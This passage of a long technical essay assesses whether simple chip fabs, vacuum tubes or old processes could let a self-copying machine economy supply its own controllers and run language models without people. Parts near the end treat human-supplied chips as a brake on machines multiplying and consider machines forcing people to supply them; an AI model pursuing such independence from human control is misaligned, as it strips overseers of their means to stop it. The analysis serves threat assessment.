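Photoresist was the only major chemical Zeloof found hard to get. Modern resist can cost $8,000 a gallon, but coating a small wafer takes only a few millilitres, at about $2 each. The bigger obstacle is that suppliers won't ship to individuals or home addresses.

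*DIY Photoresist* describes Zeloof's attempt to make photoresist at home during a school holiday. He considered gelatin treated with a chromium salt, an early candidate, but it breaks down in hydrofluoric acid stronger than about 1% and decomposes even in the dark. He chose poly(vinyl cinnamate), which Kodak and Bell Labs developed to solve both problems. It is a negative resist, meaning that light links its molecules together, so the exposed areas stay on the wafer when the developer removes the rest.

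Zeloof used less than $50 worth of glassware and a hotplate, and worked in dim indoor light. He baked the coated samples at 50 °C for a minute, exposed them with a glue-curing lamp, and developed them in a common solvent for another minute. A good film needs only seconds under that lamp, and sunlight works too.

He spent about two weeks on the project and calls it incomplete. The project shows that the equipment for making a 1950s resist is cheap, but not that the resist he made can survive a full chip process. Industry soon replaced this type of resist with a rubber-based one that stuck to silicon better. Poor adhesion is a serious weakness in a process that depends on acid etching.

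The substitution also leaves the fab dependent on the organic chemical industry. The usual recipe combines polyvinyl alcohol, a plastic, with cinnamoyl chloride, and a self-sufficient factory would have to make both, along with the solvents. These are ordinary bulk chemicals and take much less precision to make than modern resist, but each one adds reactors, catalysts and feedstocks to what the factory has to make.

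Other home chipmakers have looked for products they can buy more easily. Hackaday's *Silicon Photolithography The PCB Way* (2023) reports on a hobbyist who turned to materials for making circuit boards. Zeloof says that acrylic dissolved in solvent will work as a resist for electron beams. *I could not resist* shows how to make cheap resists and developers for a home-built electron-beam writer. Acrylic is simpler to make than a light-sensitive resist, but using it would limit the fab to the slow writing speed of an electron beam.

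### Making chips without computers

The most complex parts of Hacker Fab's projector are much more advanced than anything it can print. Its micromirror chip has about 2.07 million mirrors, each above a memory cell of about six transistors. The chip therefore has more than 12 million transistors, which would cover a square 26 cm on a side at the density of the Intel 4004. The PC that runs the alignment software contains billions of transistors.

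None of these electronics can be strictly necessary at 10 µm, because Intel made the first commercial microprocessor, the 4004, with equipment that contained no microprocessors. In the 1960s and early 1970s, chipmakers drew each layer at several hundred times its final size and cut the pattern by knife into red film on a clear backing. They shrank the image photographically, usually in two stages, and repeated it across a glass plate to make the mask. At 400 times final size, a 10 µm line is 4 mm wide and a chip the size of the 4004 is well over a metre across.

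In *Retro Builds*, Mitchell (2016) describes a home version that shrinks a design by up to 40 times, but warns that it isn't meant for practical devices. At that reduction, a 10 µm line starts out 0.4 mm wide, which is about the limit of the vinyl cutter that Ellsworth used. A knife, a good lens and a photographic plate could therefore replace the micromirror chip. Every change to the design would require a new plate, and the fab would need a supply of the silver salts that make the plates sensitive to light.

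The rest of the fab also ran by hand or on analogue circuits. A technician looked through a microscope and turned screws to line up the mask, timed each step with a clock, and judged the thickness of the oxide by its colour. An analogue controller adjusted the furnace's power using the signal from a thermocouple, a pair of joined metals that produces a small voltage when hot.

This history is less helpful for a fab run by machines, because the old fabs did without cameras and computers by relying on technicians' eyes, hands and judgement. A robot that takes over those jobs needs an image sensor, motor controllers and a processor, so electronics that are only convenient in a garage are necessary in a fab without people.

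Special-purpose machinery could do some of the work with much less computing. For example, a pair of light sensors could detect when marks on the mask and wafer overlap, and a few amplifiers could drive the motors until the marks line up. Fixing mistakes is harder to reduce to a simple circuit. When the first 4004 wafers failed, Faggin had to work out from the dead chips that someone had skipped a step. A fab without people would need an AI system that could diagnose such failures, and the hardware to run it.

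### Building the equipment

An ordinary machine shop could make much of a small fab's equipment. The frames, stages, screws and pump bodies are metal parts, and the furnace in Toronto is mostly wire and brick. A workshop can also grind a lens surface much more accurate than any of its machines, because rubbing two glass discs together with fine grit wears both towards matching spherical curves.

Hacker Fab builds its own tools but still buys its vacuum pumps. Fab2, which has a much larger staff, says it makes its own. The simplest pump for a high vacuum is the diffusion pump, which has no moving parts. It boils an oil, and jets of the vapour carry air molecules towards the outlet, where an ordinary mechanical pump removes them. A workshop could weld one together, but it would need an oil that hardly evaporates when cool. The furnace's quartz tube is harder to make, because quartz softens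 only at several hundred degrees above the furnace's operating temperature.

A small fab might be able to make the electronics for its own furnace. The controller needs an amplifier that compares the thermocouple's voltage with a fixed reference, and Zeloof's Z1 contained two amplifiers of that general kind. The common type of thermocouple produces about 40 microvolts per degree, so the amplifier has to detect a change of about 80 microvolts for the controller to hold the furnace within 2 °C.

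That is difficult with home-made transistors, because the thresholds of two supposedly identical ones could easily differ by 5 millivolts, equivalent to an error of 125 °C. The operator can correct a constant error by checking the furnace against a metal with a known melting point. But if sodium in the gate oxide makes the difference drift by 1 millivolt, the furnace temperature changes by 25 °C. The fab would need very clean oxide, or bipolar transistors, whose voltages match better. With either one, a process that makes only a few good transistors at a time could still produce the fab's temperature controller. The robot's camera and processor would be much harder to make.

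### Vacuum tubes instead of chips

A factory could also use vacuum tubes instead of chips, as Ellery proposes in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) for a factory that copies itself on the Moon. Ellery argues that a self-copying system could not include a modern chip plant, because such a plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 different processes. In a vacuum tube, a hot cathode gives off electrons, which cross an empty space to an anode. The voltage on a wire grid between the cathode and anode controls the current, so the tube can act as a switch or an amplifier, as a transistor does.

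Ellery gives a fuller list of objections in *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2022):

- The Moon lacks common chipmaking chemicals.
- The process needs tightly controlled conditions.
- It also needs extreme temperatures.
- Finished chips cope badly with lunar radiation and swings in temperature.
- Chip plants are extremely expensive.

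Few of these objections apply on Earth. The chemicals are plentiful, and the ground is well shielded from radiation. Home chipmakers have worked without a cleanroom, and their furnaces reach the necessary temperatures. Vacuum tubes also involve high temperatures, because their cathodes run at 800 to 1,200 °C. Ellery would make the cathode's filament from tungsten, which melts at 3,422 °C, so the factory would have to form it from compressed powder.

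The $10 billion is the price of a huge modern fab, whereas a Minimal Fab line starts at $5.8 million. The teaching laboratory at Ellery's own university, Carleton, is a better counterexample. It makes chips designed by students, with 5 µm silicon-gate NMOS transistors. Students get working chips within three weeks of submitting a design, and usually more than 80% of the circuits work. The laboratory still buys its supplies, so its example addresses the objection about cost but not the one about materials.

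Phosphorus, at least, looks easier to supply on the Moon than Ellery (2022) suggests in *Neural Computational Architectures from In-Situ Resources for Planetary Exploration*, which says that silicon is widely available there but dopants are not. Chips need very little dopant. In the Santa Barbara process, the 15-minute doping step leaves about 0.14 micrograms of phosphorus in each square centimetre of exposed silicon, so one gram would dope about 720 square metres. Ellery lists some lunar soils as 0.6% phosphorus, or 6 g per kilogram. Boron is a bigger problem, because the NASA team couldn't specify a way to extract it without knowing more about where it occurs.

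Chapman argues in *Microfabrication in Space Papers* that the vacuum in orbit greatly reduces the number of process steps and the complexity of the equipment needed to make chips. A fab on Earth has to use pumps to create a vacuum.

The part of Ellery's case that does apply on Earth is that a self-copying system should use as few materials, kinds of part and processes as possible. Tubes do well by this standard, since they need tungsten, nickel, glass or ceramic, an alloy for the wires and some insulation. A factory can also test each tube separately and replace it when it fails, whereas one bad transistor on a chip can ruin thousands of good ones.

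The drawback of tubes, as Ellery acknowledges, is their size and power use. ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, had almost 17,500 tubes, weighed more than 25 tonnes and used 150 kW. Dividing the whole machine's power by the number of tubes gives about 8.6 watts per tube. At that rate, a processor with 2,300 tubes in place of the 4004's transistors would need about 20 kW, compared with 1 watt for the 4004 itself.

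A machine built from tubes would also break down often. Ellery cites a tube in a BBC transmitter that ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. Even if tubes lasted that long on average and failed at random, a machine with 2,300 of them would lose one about every 101 hours. A robot could replace the failed tube but would have to find it first.

Smaller tubes would use less power, but making them would again require a fab. NASA is developing vacuum transistors with nanometre-scale features, and its engineers make them with modern chipmaking methods.

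Ellery's solution is to replace the conventional processor with analogue neural networks, in which each artificial neuron is a small circuit that adds up its input voltages. Ellery's group steered a small robot around obstacles with two such neurons. Each neuron needs four operational amplifiers, a standard type of amplifier circuit, and a common 1950s model of this amplifier used two tubes. Ellery suggests the nematode worm, with 302 neurons, as a possible minimum for adaptive behaviour. A network of that size would need about 2,400 tubes, slightly more than the tube version of the 4004. The network might do more useful work than the 4004 with that many tubes, but steering around obstacles is much simpler than running a factory.

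### Importing the electronics

The opposite approach is to make everything except the electronics. RepRap, a 3D printer designed to copy itself, prints its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors, metal rods and circuit boards. A robotic machine shop could make many more of its own parts, cutting steel into copies of its lathes, mills and robot arms while people supplied the chips.

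The case for this approach is that chips weigh very little. Suppose such a machine shop fits in a one-metre cube and weighs 50 kg. Steel might make up about 92% of the material that goes into a copy, and lubricant and cutting fluid another 6%. The other 2%, or about 1 kg, would include the copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels and all the electronics. If the machine had its own sources of steel and lubricant, it would reach about 98% closure by weight.

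Weight is a sensible measure for a lunar factory because launches are expensive. Ellery assumes that landing each kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, so importing 1 kg instead of 50 would save $98 million per copy. On Earth, transport is cheap and the difficulty is in making the part. A chip that weighs a gram may depend on a longer chain of suppliers than the rest of the machine.

Imports also limit growth. If the machine shop copied itself every five weeks, one shop could become about 1,000 in a year and a billion in three. Those billion shops would need a million tonnes of imported parts, half of them in the last five weeks. The factories that supplied the parts would also have to double their output every five weeks. If they could make only a million kits a year, the number of shops could not grow by more than a million a year, however fast each one could copy itself.

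Measuring imports by weight misses some of them. A practical version of this machine shop would probably run its AI model in a distant data centre and ask people for help with problems the model couldn't solve. It would then depend on the most advanced chips in existence as well as the simple ones in its motors, and it would also rely on information from outside.

Importing electronics is a good way to expand manufacturing while the human economy is still working, but it fails Cotra's test because the machines could not keep going indefinitely without people. Stored or salvaged chips would only delay the failure. A million machines whose electronics last 20 years need 50,000 replacement sets a year to keep their numbers steady.

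This dependence can be useful to people. Ellery proposes making a lunar factory rely on imported salt, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Whoever ships the salt could then stop the machines from multiplying out of control by withholding it. Salt wouldn't work for this on Earth, where the sea is full of it. Chips could serve the same purpose, but only as long as the machines can't make their own or force people to keep supplying them.

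## What the chips could run: machine controllers and AI models

A machine economy would need chips for two jobs. One is controlling machines, such as holding a furnace at a set temperature or moving a cutting tool along a path. The other is running the AI that decides what to make and how to fix it. Chips of the 1970s can do much of the control work, but running a single language model would take tens of millions of them.

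### Three early computers

*A computer built from NOR gates* compares the computing power of the Apollo Guidance Computer to that of an early microprocessor. The table compares it with the Intel 4004 and the MOS 6502, using typical values for a 6502 with a 1 MHz clock.

| | Apollo computer | Intel 4004 | MOS 6502 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second | up to 85,000 | 92,000 | about 300,000 |
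| Bits handled at once | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Working memory | 3.8 kilobytes | up to 0.64 kilobytes | up to 64 kilobytes, shared with the program |
| Program memory | 69 kilobytes | up to 4 kilobytes | – |
| Power | 55–70 W | 0.45 W | under 1 W |

The Apollo computer's speed and memory come from ibiblio's *The Apollo spacecraft*, which also lists its power supply as 2.5 amps at 28 V, or 70 W. Infoage's *The Apollo Guidance Computer* (2009) gives 55 W. The 4004's speed comes from WikiChip. The chip typically draws 30 milliamps at 15 V, or 0.45 W, according to its original data sheet, Intel's *MCS-4 Micro Computer Set* (1971). The 1 W often quoted for the 4004 is the data sheet's limit on how much power the chip can safely dissipate.

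A processor also needs memory chips, which in 1971 together used far more power than the processor. Each of Intel's read-only chips held 2,048 bits and drew 15 milliamps, and each writable chip held 320 bits and drew 17 milliamps. A 4004 processor with all the memory it could address without extra logic had 16 of each, so the full set of 33 chips used about 8 W.

The Apollo engineers stored everything in magnetic cores, small rings threaded with wire. Hall explains in *The Apollo Guidance Computer* that the wiring pattern of the fixed memory permanently set the program, which made this memory very reliable and five times as dense as the erasable kind. A small fab that can't make many good memory cells could also use magnetic cores.

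### What they could control

Intel sold the 4004 for uses including measuring systems and "numeric and process control". Whether it is fast enough for a job depends mostly on how often the machine needs a correction.

A furnace heats up slowly, so one correction a second is enough. A standard controller multiplies the temperature error, its running total and its rate of change each by a constant, then adds the results. The 4004 takes 850 microseconds to add two eight-digit numbers, and roughly half that for four-digit numbers. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by repeated addition takes about 18 additions, or about 10 milliseconds with overheads. The three multiplications therefore take about 3% of each second, so one 4004 could control about two dozen furnaces.

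A motor may need a correction every millisecond. The 4004 can execute only 92 instructions in that time. A 6502 has 1,000 clock cycles, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 150 of them, so a simple speed controller with two multiplications fits easily. The coils of a modern brushless motor need corrections perhaps 20,000 times a second, which is too fast for either chip, but an analogue circuit can do that part.

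Controlling a machine tool takes little arithmetic. If each pulse to a motor moves the tool by 10 µm, cutting at 10 mm per second takes 1,000 pulses a second on each axis. The controller only has to keep a running sum for each axis and send a pulse when the sum overflows, which takes about 60 cycles on a 6502. Engineers at MIT demonstrated a milling machine run by numerical instructions in 1952, using vacuum tubes.

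The 6502 family has also run robot arms. The PUMA, an industrial arm of around 1980, used a version of the 6502 for each of its six joints. Each chip corrected its joint's position about once a millisecond, while a small computer worked out the arm's path. The arm repeated movements that someone had taught it and could not see what it was picking up.

| Task | Corrections per second | 4004 | 6502 |
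|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace temperature | 1 | yes | yes |
| Speed of a simple motor | 1,000 | no | yes |
| Three-axis machine tool | 1,000 | one axis at most | yes |
| Coil current in a brushless motor | 20,000 | no | no |
| Six-jointed arm on a taught path | 1,000 per joint | no | one chip per joint, plus a path computer |
| Recognising objects on video | 30–60 | no | no |
| Dexterous hand with a learned controller | 50 | no | no |

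Even the jobs marked "yes" leave little spare capacity for unexpected work. During the Apollo 11 landing, a radar set to the wrong mode used up so much of the computer's time that the computer raised alarms and began dropping low-priority tasks. The landing succeeded because the programmers had planned for overload.

These chips are far too slow for vision. A modest camera with 640 by 480 pixels produces 9 million pixel values a second at 30 frames a second, or about 30 for every instruction a 6502 can execute. *A 201.4 GOPS 496 mW Real-Time Multi-Object Recognition Processor* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2010) describes a 130 nm chip that recognises up to ten objects at once in video of that size, at 60 frames a second. In tests on 50 office objects, it was right 92% of the time. The chip has 3.7 million gates and a peak speed of 201 billion operations a second, which would take about 670,000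 6502s to match.

Simpler kinds of vision need much less. In the early 1990s, engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a neural-network chip called ANNA with 0.9 µm features. It read 1,000 handwritten digits a second and got about 5% of them wrong (Säckinger, Boser and colleagues, *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition*, 1992). The network had 136,000 connections, each multiplying an input by a stored weight and adding the result to a sum. A 6502 with a multiplication table in memory would take about four seconds to read each digit. Another Bell chip, described by Graf, Janow and colleagues in *Reconfigurable Neural Net Chip with 32K Connections*, found edges and corners in images, which might be enough to align a mask or find a part on a tray.

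A dexterous robot hand needs vision, touch and a controller that can cope with unfamiliar objects. A neural network controller with only 10 million weights, running 50 times a second, would need 500 million multiplications a second. A 6502 running at 1 MHz takes about 150 cycles per multiplication, so the controller would need 75,000 of them. The networks that steer today's general-purpose robots often have billions of weights. Chips from the 1970s could therefore run a factory of fixed machines and robot arms that repeat taught movements, but not the robots that repair those machines.

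### Why smaller transistors compute more cheaply

Switching a transistor means charging or discharging a small capacitor, which uses an energy of roughly

E = C × V²

where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if a designer divides every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The capacitance and the voltage both fall by k, so the energy falls by k³. The transistor also switches k times faster, and k² times as many fit in the same area. A chip shrunk this way does k³ times as many operations per second in each square centimetre and uses no more power than before.

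Halving the feature size therefore gave eight times the computing for the same power and silicon. The rule describes the trend well down to about 90 nm, although manufacturers didn't follow it exactly and for years kept the supply voltage at 5 V so that chips would work together.

The rule weakened because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor needs a low threshold to switch quickly at a low supply voltage, but lowering the threshold makes it leak more current when it is off. At room temperature, the threshold must drop by at least 60 millivolts to raise the leakage tenfold, and in practice by 80 to 100. Lowering it by 0.3 V therefore multiplies the leakage by 1,000 or more, which is too much for a chip with a billion transistors. The gate oxide had also become so thin, at little more than 1 nm, that electrons passed straight through it.

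With the supply voltage stuck near 1 V, shrinking transistors by a factor of k cuts the energy per switch only by a factor of k. If the clock still speeds up by k, the power per square centimetre rises by k², and the chip overheats. This is why processor clocks stalled at 3 to 4 GHz around 2005. Calculations per joule doubled about every year and a half until 2000, and about every 2.7 years since. AI hardware has improved slightly faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that its performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, doubling every 2.4 years.

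### Computing per watt and per square centimetre

The table gives peak speeds for real chips and counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The operations differ a good deal from chip to chip, so small differences in speed between rows are not meaningful.

| Feature size | Chip | Type of operation | Per second per watt | Per second per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | Intel 4004 | 4-bit instruction | 0.2 million | 0.8 million |
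| 0.9 µm | ANNA | 6-bit weight, 3-bit input | – | 2.5 billion |
| about 1 µm | Bell Labs chip, 1990 | 1-bit weight and input | 250 billion | – |
| 130 nm | Object-recognition chip | mixed | at most 410 billion | 410 billion |
| 65 nm | Driver-assistance chip | mixed | 860 billion | 3.1 trillion |
| 28 nm | Google's first TPU | 8-bit | 1.2 trillion | 28 trillion |
| 5 nm class | NVIDIA B300 | 4-bit | 11 trillion | 940 trillion |

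No single 1 µm chip has figures for both speed and power. In *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, Sackinger, Boser and Jackel report up to 400 million connections a second from a 4.5 by 7 mm die, but not its power. They say the circuit board around the chip limited its speed, and that better control hardware could make it up to ten times faster. Intel's ETANN, an analogue neural chip made on a 1 µm process, reached 2 billion connections a second, according to WikiChip.

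The energy figure comes from *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990), which describes a chip that handles over 100 billion connections a second on less than 0.8 W. The chip's feature size is probably close to ANNA's, since the same laboratory made both at about the same time. Its efficiency looks almost as good as the 130 nm chip's only because each connection is a single bit. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit input takes 32 one-bit products, which cuts the efficiency to about 8 billion operations per second per watt.

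Kim and colleagues measured their chip's power use, 496 mW, while it was recognising objects. It may not have been running at peak speed then, so its efficiency figure is an upper limit. The 65 nm chip from KAIST, a Korean university, helps cars judge distances with two cameras. KAIST (2016) gives its peak speed as 502 billion operations a second, on a die 4 mm square.

The last two rows use the manufacturers' specifications. Google put its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, into its data centres in 2015. The B300 is from the NVIDIA generation before Rubin. Its efficiency in the table is nine times the TPU's, partly because its figure is for 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the B300 does about 3.6 trillion operations per second per watt, only three times as many as the TPU, which was made on a 28 nm process. Per square centimetre, the B300 does about 11 times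 as much 8-bit work as the TPU, but it gives off nearly 90 W, compared with 23 W for the TPU and about 4 W for the 4004.

### A model with 10 billion parameters

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the hardware has to read every weight and multiply it by an input, so a model with 10 billion weights needs about 10 billion multiply-and-add operations per token. The hardware also has to compare each new token with the earlier ones, but this adds little work for short texts.

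At 4 bits each, the weights take up 40 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes. In memory chips of 1,024 bits, the standard size in 1970, that is

40,000,000,000 / 1,024 ≈ 39 million chips

The 4004 has no multiply instruction. Assume that it needs 100 instructions to fetch a weight, multiply it by an 8-bit input and add the product to a sum. One token then takes a trillion instructions:

10¹² / 92,000 ≈ 11 million seconds ≈ 126 days

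At 0.45 W, the processor uses 4.9 megajoules (MJ) in that time, about as much as an electric heater uses in an hour and a half. The next table repeats the calculation for later chips. The totals include the energy for reading the weights from memory, which I take from typical data sheets to be about 12 nanojoules per bit for 1 µm chips, 0.2 for 130 nm and 0.01 for 28 nm.

| Feature size | Memory chips for the weights | Energy for arithmetic | Total energy per token | Time per token |
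|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 39 million of 1,024 bits | 4.9 MJ | over 5 MJ | 126 days on one 4004 |
| 1 µm | 38,000 of 1 megabit | about 3 J | about 500 J | 25 s on one ANNA |
| 130 nm | 149 of 256 megabits | 0.05 J | about 8 J | 0.13 s |
| 28 nm | 10 of 4 gigabits | 0.02 J | about 0.4 J | 0.15 s |
| 5 nm class (B300) | in the same package | 0.002 J | about 1 J for one user | about 2 ms |

At 1 µm and below, fetching the weights takes far more energy than multiplying them. Fetching also limits the speed at 130 and 28 nm. The TPU could do the arithmetic for a token in 0.2 milliseconds, but it read its memory at 34 gigabytes a second, so reading the 5 gigabytes of weights would take 0.15 seconds.

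The B300 uses more energy than the 28 nm row because a chip built for thousands of users wastes energy when it serves only one. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a B300 running a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a long text in memory. The chip took 2.15 milliseconds and 994 millijoules (mJ) per token. In their simulation of the multiplying circuits alone, at the 5 nm class and 246 femtojoules per operation, the arithmetic used only 0.89 mJ per token. The rest went on software overheads, moving data and keeping idle circuits powered. With 16 users sharing the chip, the energy per token fell to 347 mJ. Both researchers work for Exstill, which is designing a competing chip, and they estimate that careful tuning of the B300's software would halve the gap.

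Whether a row counts as practical depends on how large a machine is acceptable. At 1 µm, writing five tokens a second would take about 125 ANNA chips, 38,000 memory chips and at least 2.5 kilowatts. That machine would fill a room, but it is conceivable, since the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 already had 2 gigabytes of memory. At 350 nm, memory chips held 64 megabits, so about 600 of them would hold the weights. Scaling from the other rows suggests the machine would need a few hundred watts for the same speed. It would fit in a cabinet, so 350 nm is roughly the largest feature size at which running the model is practical. At 130 nm, the machine would fit on a few circuit boards.

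These estimates assume the fab can make dense memory as well as logic. Dense memory stores charge in deep trenches or tall stacks, which need their own process. A fab that can only make logic would have to build each memory cell from six transistors, which takes several times as much silicon.

### Language-model chips on older processes

In a paper on a language-model accelerator with stacked memory, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a chip they made on a 55 nm process. They report that four of these chips together run LLaMA2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, at 17.8 tokens a second and 0.123 J per token. At the same efficiency, a 10-billion-parameter model would run at about 12 tokens a second and use 0.18 J per token.

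The system reaches this speed with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them in one pass, so its weights cross the memory connection once for several tokens instead of once for each. The small model's weights sit in 8 megabytes of memory stacked on each chip.

Dong and colleagues made and tested the chip, but they only modelled the standard external memory included in the comparison. Factories make that memory, LPDDR3, with processes of about 30 nm or finer. A machine economy limited to 55 nm would need more memory chips, perhaps 40 of 1 gigabit each for the 10-billion-parameter model, and would use more energy to read them.

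Researchers have also published several language-model chips at 28 nm. Dong and colleagues cite one called CELLA, which generates 31 tokens a second, and a circuit by Wang and colleagues that reaches 126.7 trillion operations per second per watt. That is more than ten times the B300's efficiency, but the figure is for a block of memory that does arithmetic in place. A complete system also has to bring in the weights that don't fit in the block.

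Hobbyists have run tiny language models on much older processors. Llama2.c64 runs a 260,000-parameter model that writes children's stories on a Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer whose processor is a close relative of the 6502. The model takes about eight minutes to produce each token. At that rate, a 10-billion-parameter model would take about seven months per token, even if the computer could hold it.

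### Storing each weight in fewer bits

The simplest way to narrow the gap is to make the weights smaller. This accounted for most of the 55 nm chip's improvement. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights in the large model, with 8-bit inputs, made the system 3.8 to 3.9 times faster. The speedup nearly matches the fourfold reduction in data, as expected if memory limits the speed.

Some models limit each weight to −1, 0 or 1. The hardware then needs no multipliers, because it only has to add, subtract or skip each input. A weight with three possible values carries 1.58 bits of information, so 10 billion weights would need about 16 billion bits, instead of 40 billion at 4 bits each. The developer has to train the model this way from the start to get good results, so a machine economy could not simply convert the best models it inherited.

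### Fixing the weights in the wiring

A finished model's weights don't change, so a fab can build them into the chip. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a read-only memory that stores two three-valued weights in each transistor, with the circuits for addition right beside it. According to the paper, earlier designs of this type would need more than 1,000 cm² of silicon for a 7-billion-parameter model, even on an advanced process.

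At 10 µm, the 10 billion 4-bit weights would fill about 19.5 million of Intel's 2,048-bit read-only chips. If each transistor could hold two three-valued weights, 2.4 million chips would be enough. That is still a huge number, but read-only chips are far easier to make than writable ones, and they keep their contents without power.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes storing a model's weights in the pattern of a chip's metal wires. It claims 5,555 times the throughput of NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022, and 1,047 times the energy efficiency. These figures are for a design, and they compare a chip that can run only one model with a chip that can run any. The method also cuts the cost of masks by a factor of 112, which matters because each new model needs new chips.

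A less rigid design keeps part of the model changeable. *ROMA* (2025) puts the main model in read-only memory and small sets of extra weights, called adapters, in rewritable memory, so the owner can adjust the model for a new job. Exstill's design fixes only the model's structure and lets the owner load any weights that fit it. In simulation, a model redesigned along with the chip used 0.52 mJ per token, compared with 994 mJ for a B300 serving a single user. Most of that saving comes from keeping all the data next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A 28 nm chip could save energy the same way, but it would need far more silicon to hold the same model.

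### Using many slow chips

A fab with slow transistors can also use more of them. In CMOS this can save energy, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. The 55 nm chip runs at 285 MHz on 1.40 V or 63.5 MHz on 0.89 V. By the formula above, each operation at the lower voltage takes (0.89/1.40)², or 40%, of the energy. Four or five chips running at the lower voltage could replace one at the higher voltage and use less than half the power, ignoring leakage and communication.

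Language models are easy to divide among chips. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a 370-million-parameter model spread over 24 chips, one for each block of the network. But a token has to pass through the blocks in order, so with one user most of the chips are idle at any moment. Adding chips speeds up a single token only if they share the work within a block.

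Taken to its limit, this approach makes even 10 µm look less hopeless. Suppose each of the 19.5 million read-only chips has a companion chip that only multiplies and adds. About 2,000 transistors would be enough for the companion, and at the 4004's clock speed it could finish an operation every 5.4 microseconds. It would process all 512 weights on its memory chip in 2.8 milliseconds.

If the model has 40 blocks with four steps in each, one token takes 160 × 2.8 ms, or 0.44 seconds. The machine could process 160 conversations at once, each at a different step, and produce about 360 tokens a second in total. At the power levels in Intel's data sheet, the 39 million chips would draw 13 megawatts, or 36 kilojoules per token. Running only one conversation would take nearly 6 megajoules per token, because PMOS chips use almost as much power when idle.

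The conversations would need still more chips, because a model stores some results for every token it has read. In a typical 10-billion-parameter design, these results take about 655,000 bits per token, which would fill 640 writable chips of 1,024 bits each. Storing 160 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take another 102 million memory chips. Even without those, about four chips would fail every hour if the 39 million chips lasted 10 million hours each on average. Power is a problem at 10 µm, but making, wiring and repairing so many chips looks harder.

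### What older chips cost

In 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann estimated chip prices by node in *AI Chips*, a report for CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. They concluded that using older AI chips raised overall costs at least tenfold, mainly because of electricity. The table lists their wafer prices beside unofficial ones from the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*.

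| Node | CSET's estimate, 2020 | Later unofficial price |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | – | $2,000 |
| 28 nm | – | $3,000 |
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | – |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $6,000 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $10,000 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $16,000 |
| 3 nm | – | $18,000–20,000 |
| 2 nm | – | $30,000 |

An article that CSET reproduces also lists a price per chip, which falls from $331 at 16/12 nm to $238 at 5 nm. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives 12 chips per wafer at 16/12 nm and 71 at 5 nm, so the table must be comparing the same circuit at different sizes. More recently, Tom's Hardware reported in *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* that the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm.

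At these prices, a 5 nm wafer costs about five times as much as a 28 nm one. The B300 does about 11 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per square centimetre as the TPU, so 28 nm silicon costs only about twice as much for the same work. Even though the older chip also uses three times the energy per operation, the penalty is much smaller than tenfold. CSET's estimate covers whole systems, however, and a system of older chips also needs more boards, cables and cooling.

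Better design accounts for much of the progress in AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that NVIDIA's GB300, a server version of the B300, has about 200 times the performance of the P100, a 16 nm, 610 mm² chip from 2016, and costs 5.5 times as much. The newer chip has about 2.6 times the silicon and, by CSET's ratio, about six times as many transistors per square millimetre, which together explain a factor of about 16. The remaining factor of 12 or 13 comes from faster clocks and from circuits better suited to AI. A fab with old equipment could copy most of those circuits.

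### Training

A machine economy that inherited trained models would not have to train its own to survive. It could copy the weights and adjust them with small adapters. It would need to train new models to get better ones, or ones designed for its own hardware.

Training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, so a 10-billion-parameter model needs 200 billion tokens and

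6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² operations

Developers now usually train small models on many times more text than that. Training also needs more precise numbers than running the model, and about 160 gigabytes of memory instead of 5.

A B300 that sustained 40% of its 16-bit peak would finish the run in about 140 days and use 4.7 megawatt-hours. The best graphics cards of the 28 nm generation had a peak of about 6.7 trillion operations a second and used 250 W. At 40% of that peak, one card would take about 140 years, but 1,000 cards would take under two months and use 310 megawatt-hours, less than an hour's output from a large power station. Graphics chips at 130 nm did about a fiftieth as many operations per joule, so the same run would use around 15 gigawatt-hours. The imaginary 10 µm machine with 39 million chips would need more than 50 years, even if its multipliers were precise enough.

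Older chips reach their limits much sooner with the largest models. The biggest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. About 100,000 B300s could do that in two months on 140 megawatts. Doing it in the same time with the 28 nm cards would take about 37 million cards and more than 9 gigawatts, about as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce.

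## Whether simple fabs could sustain a machine economy

If people disappeared, a machine economy would inherit the millions of AI chips they had already made, so it could run language models on those at first. To survive, it would have to make useful chips of its own before the inherited ones wore out.

### The argument for a minimal chip industry

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts a new kind of AI that learns as efficiently as a human brain. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could run it at human level and speed.

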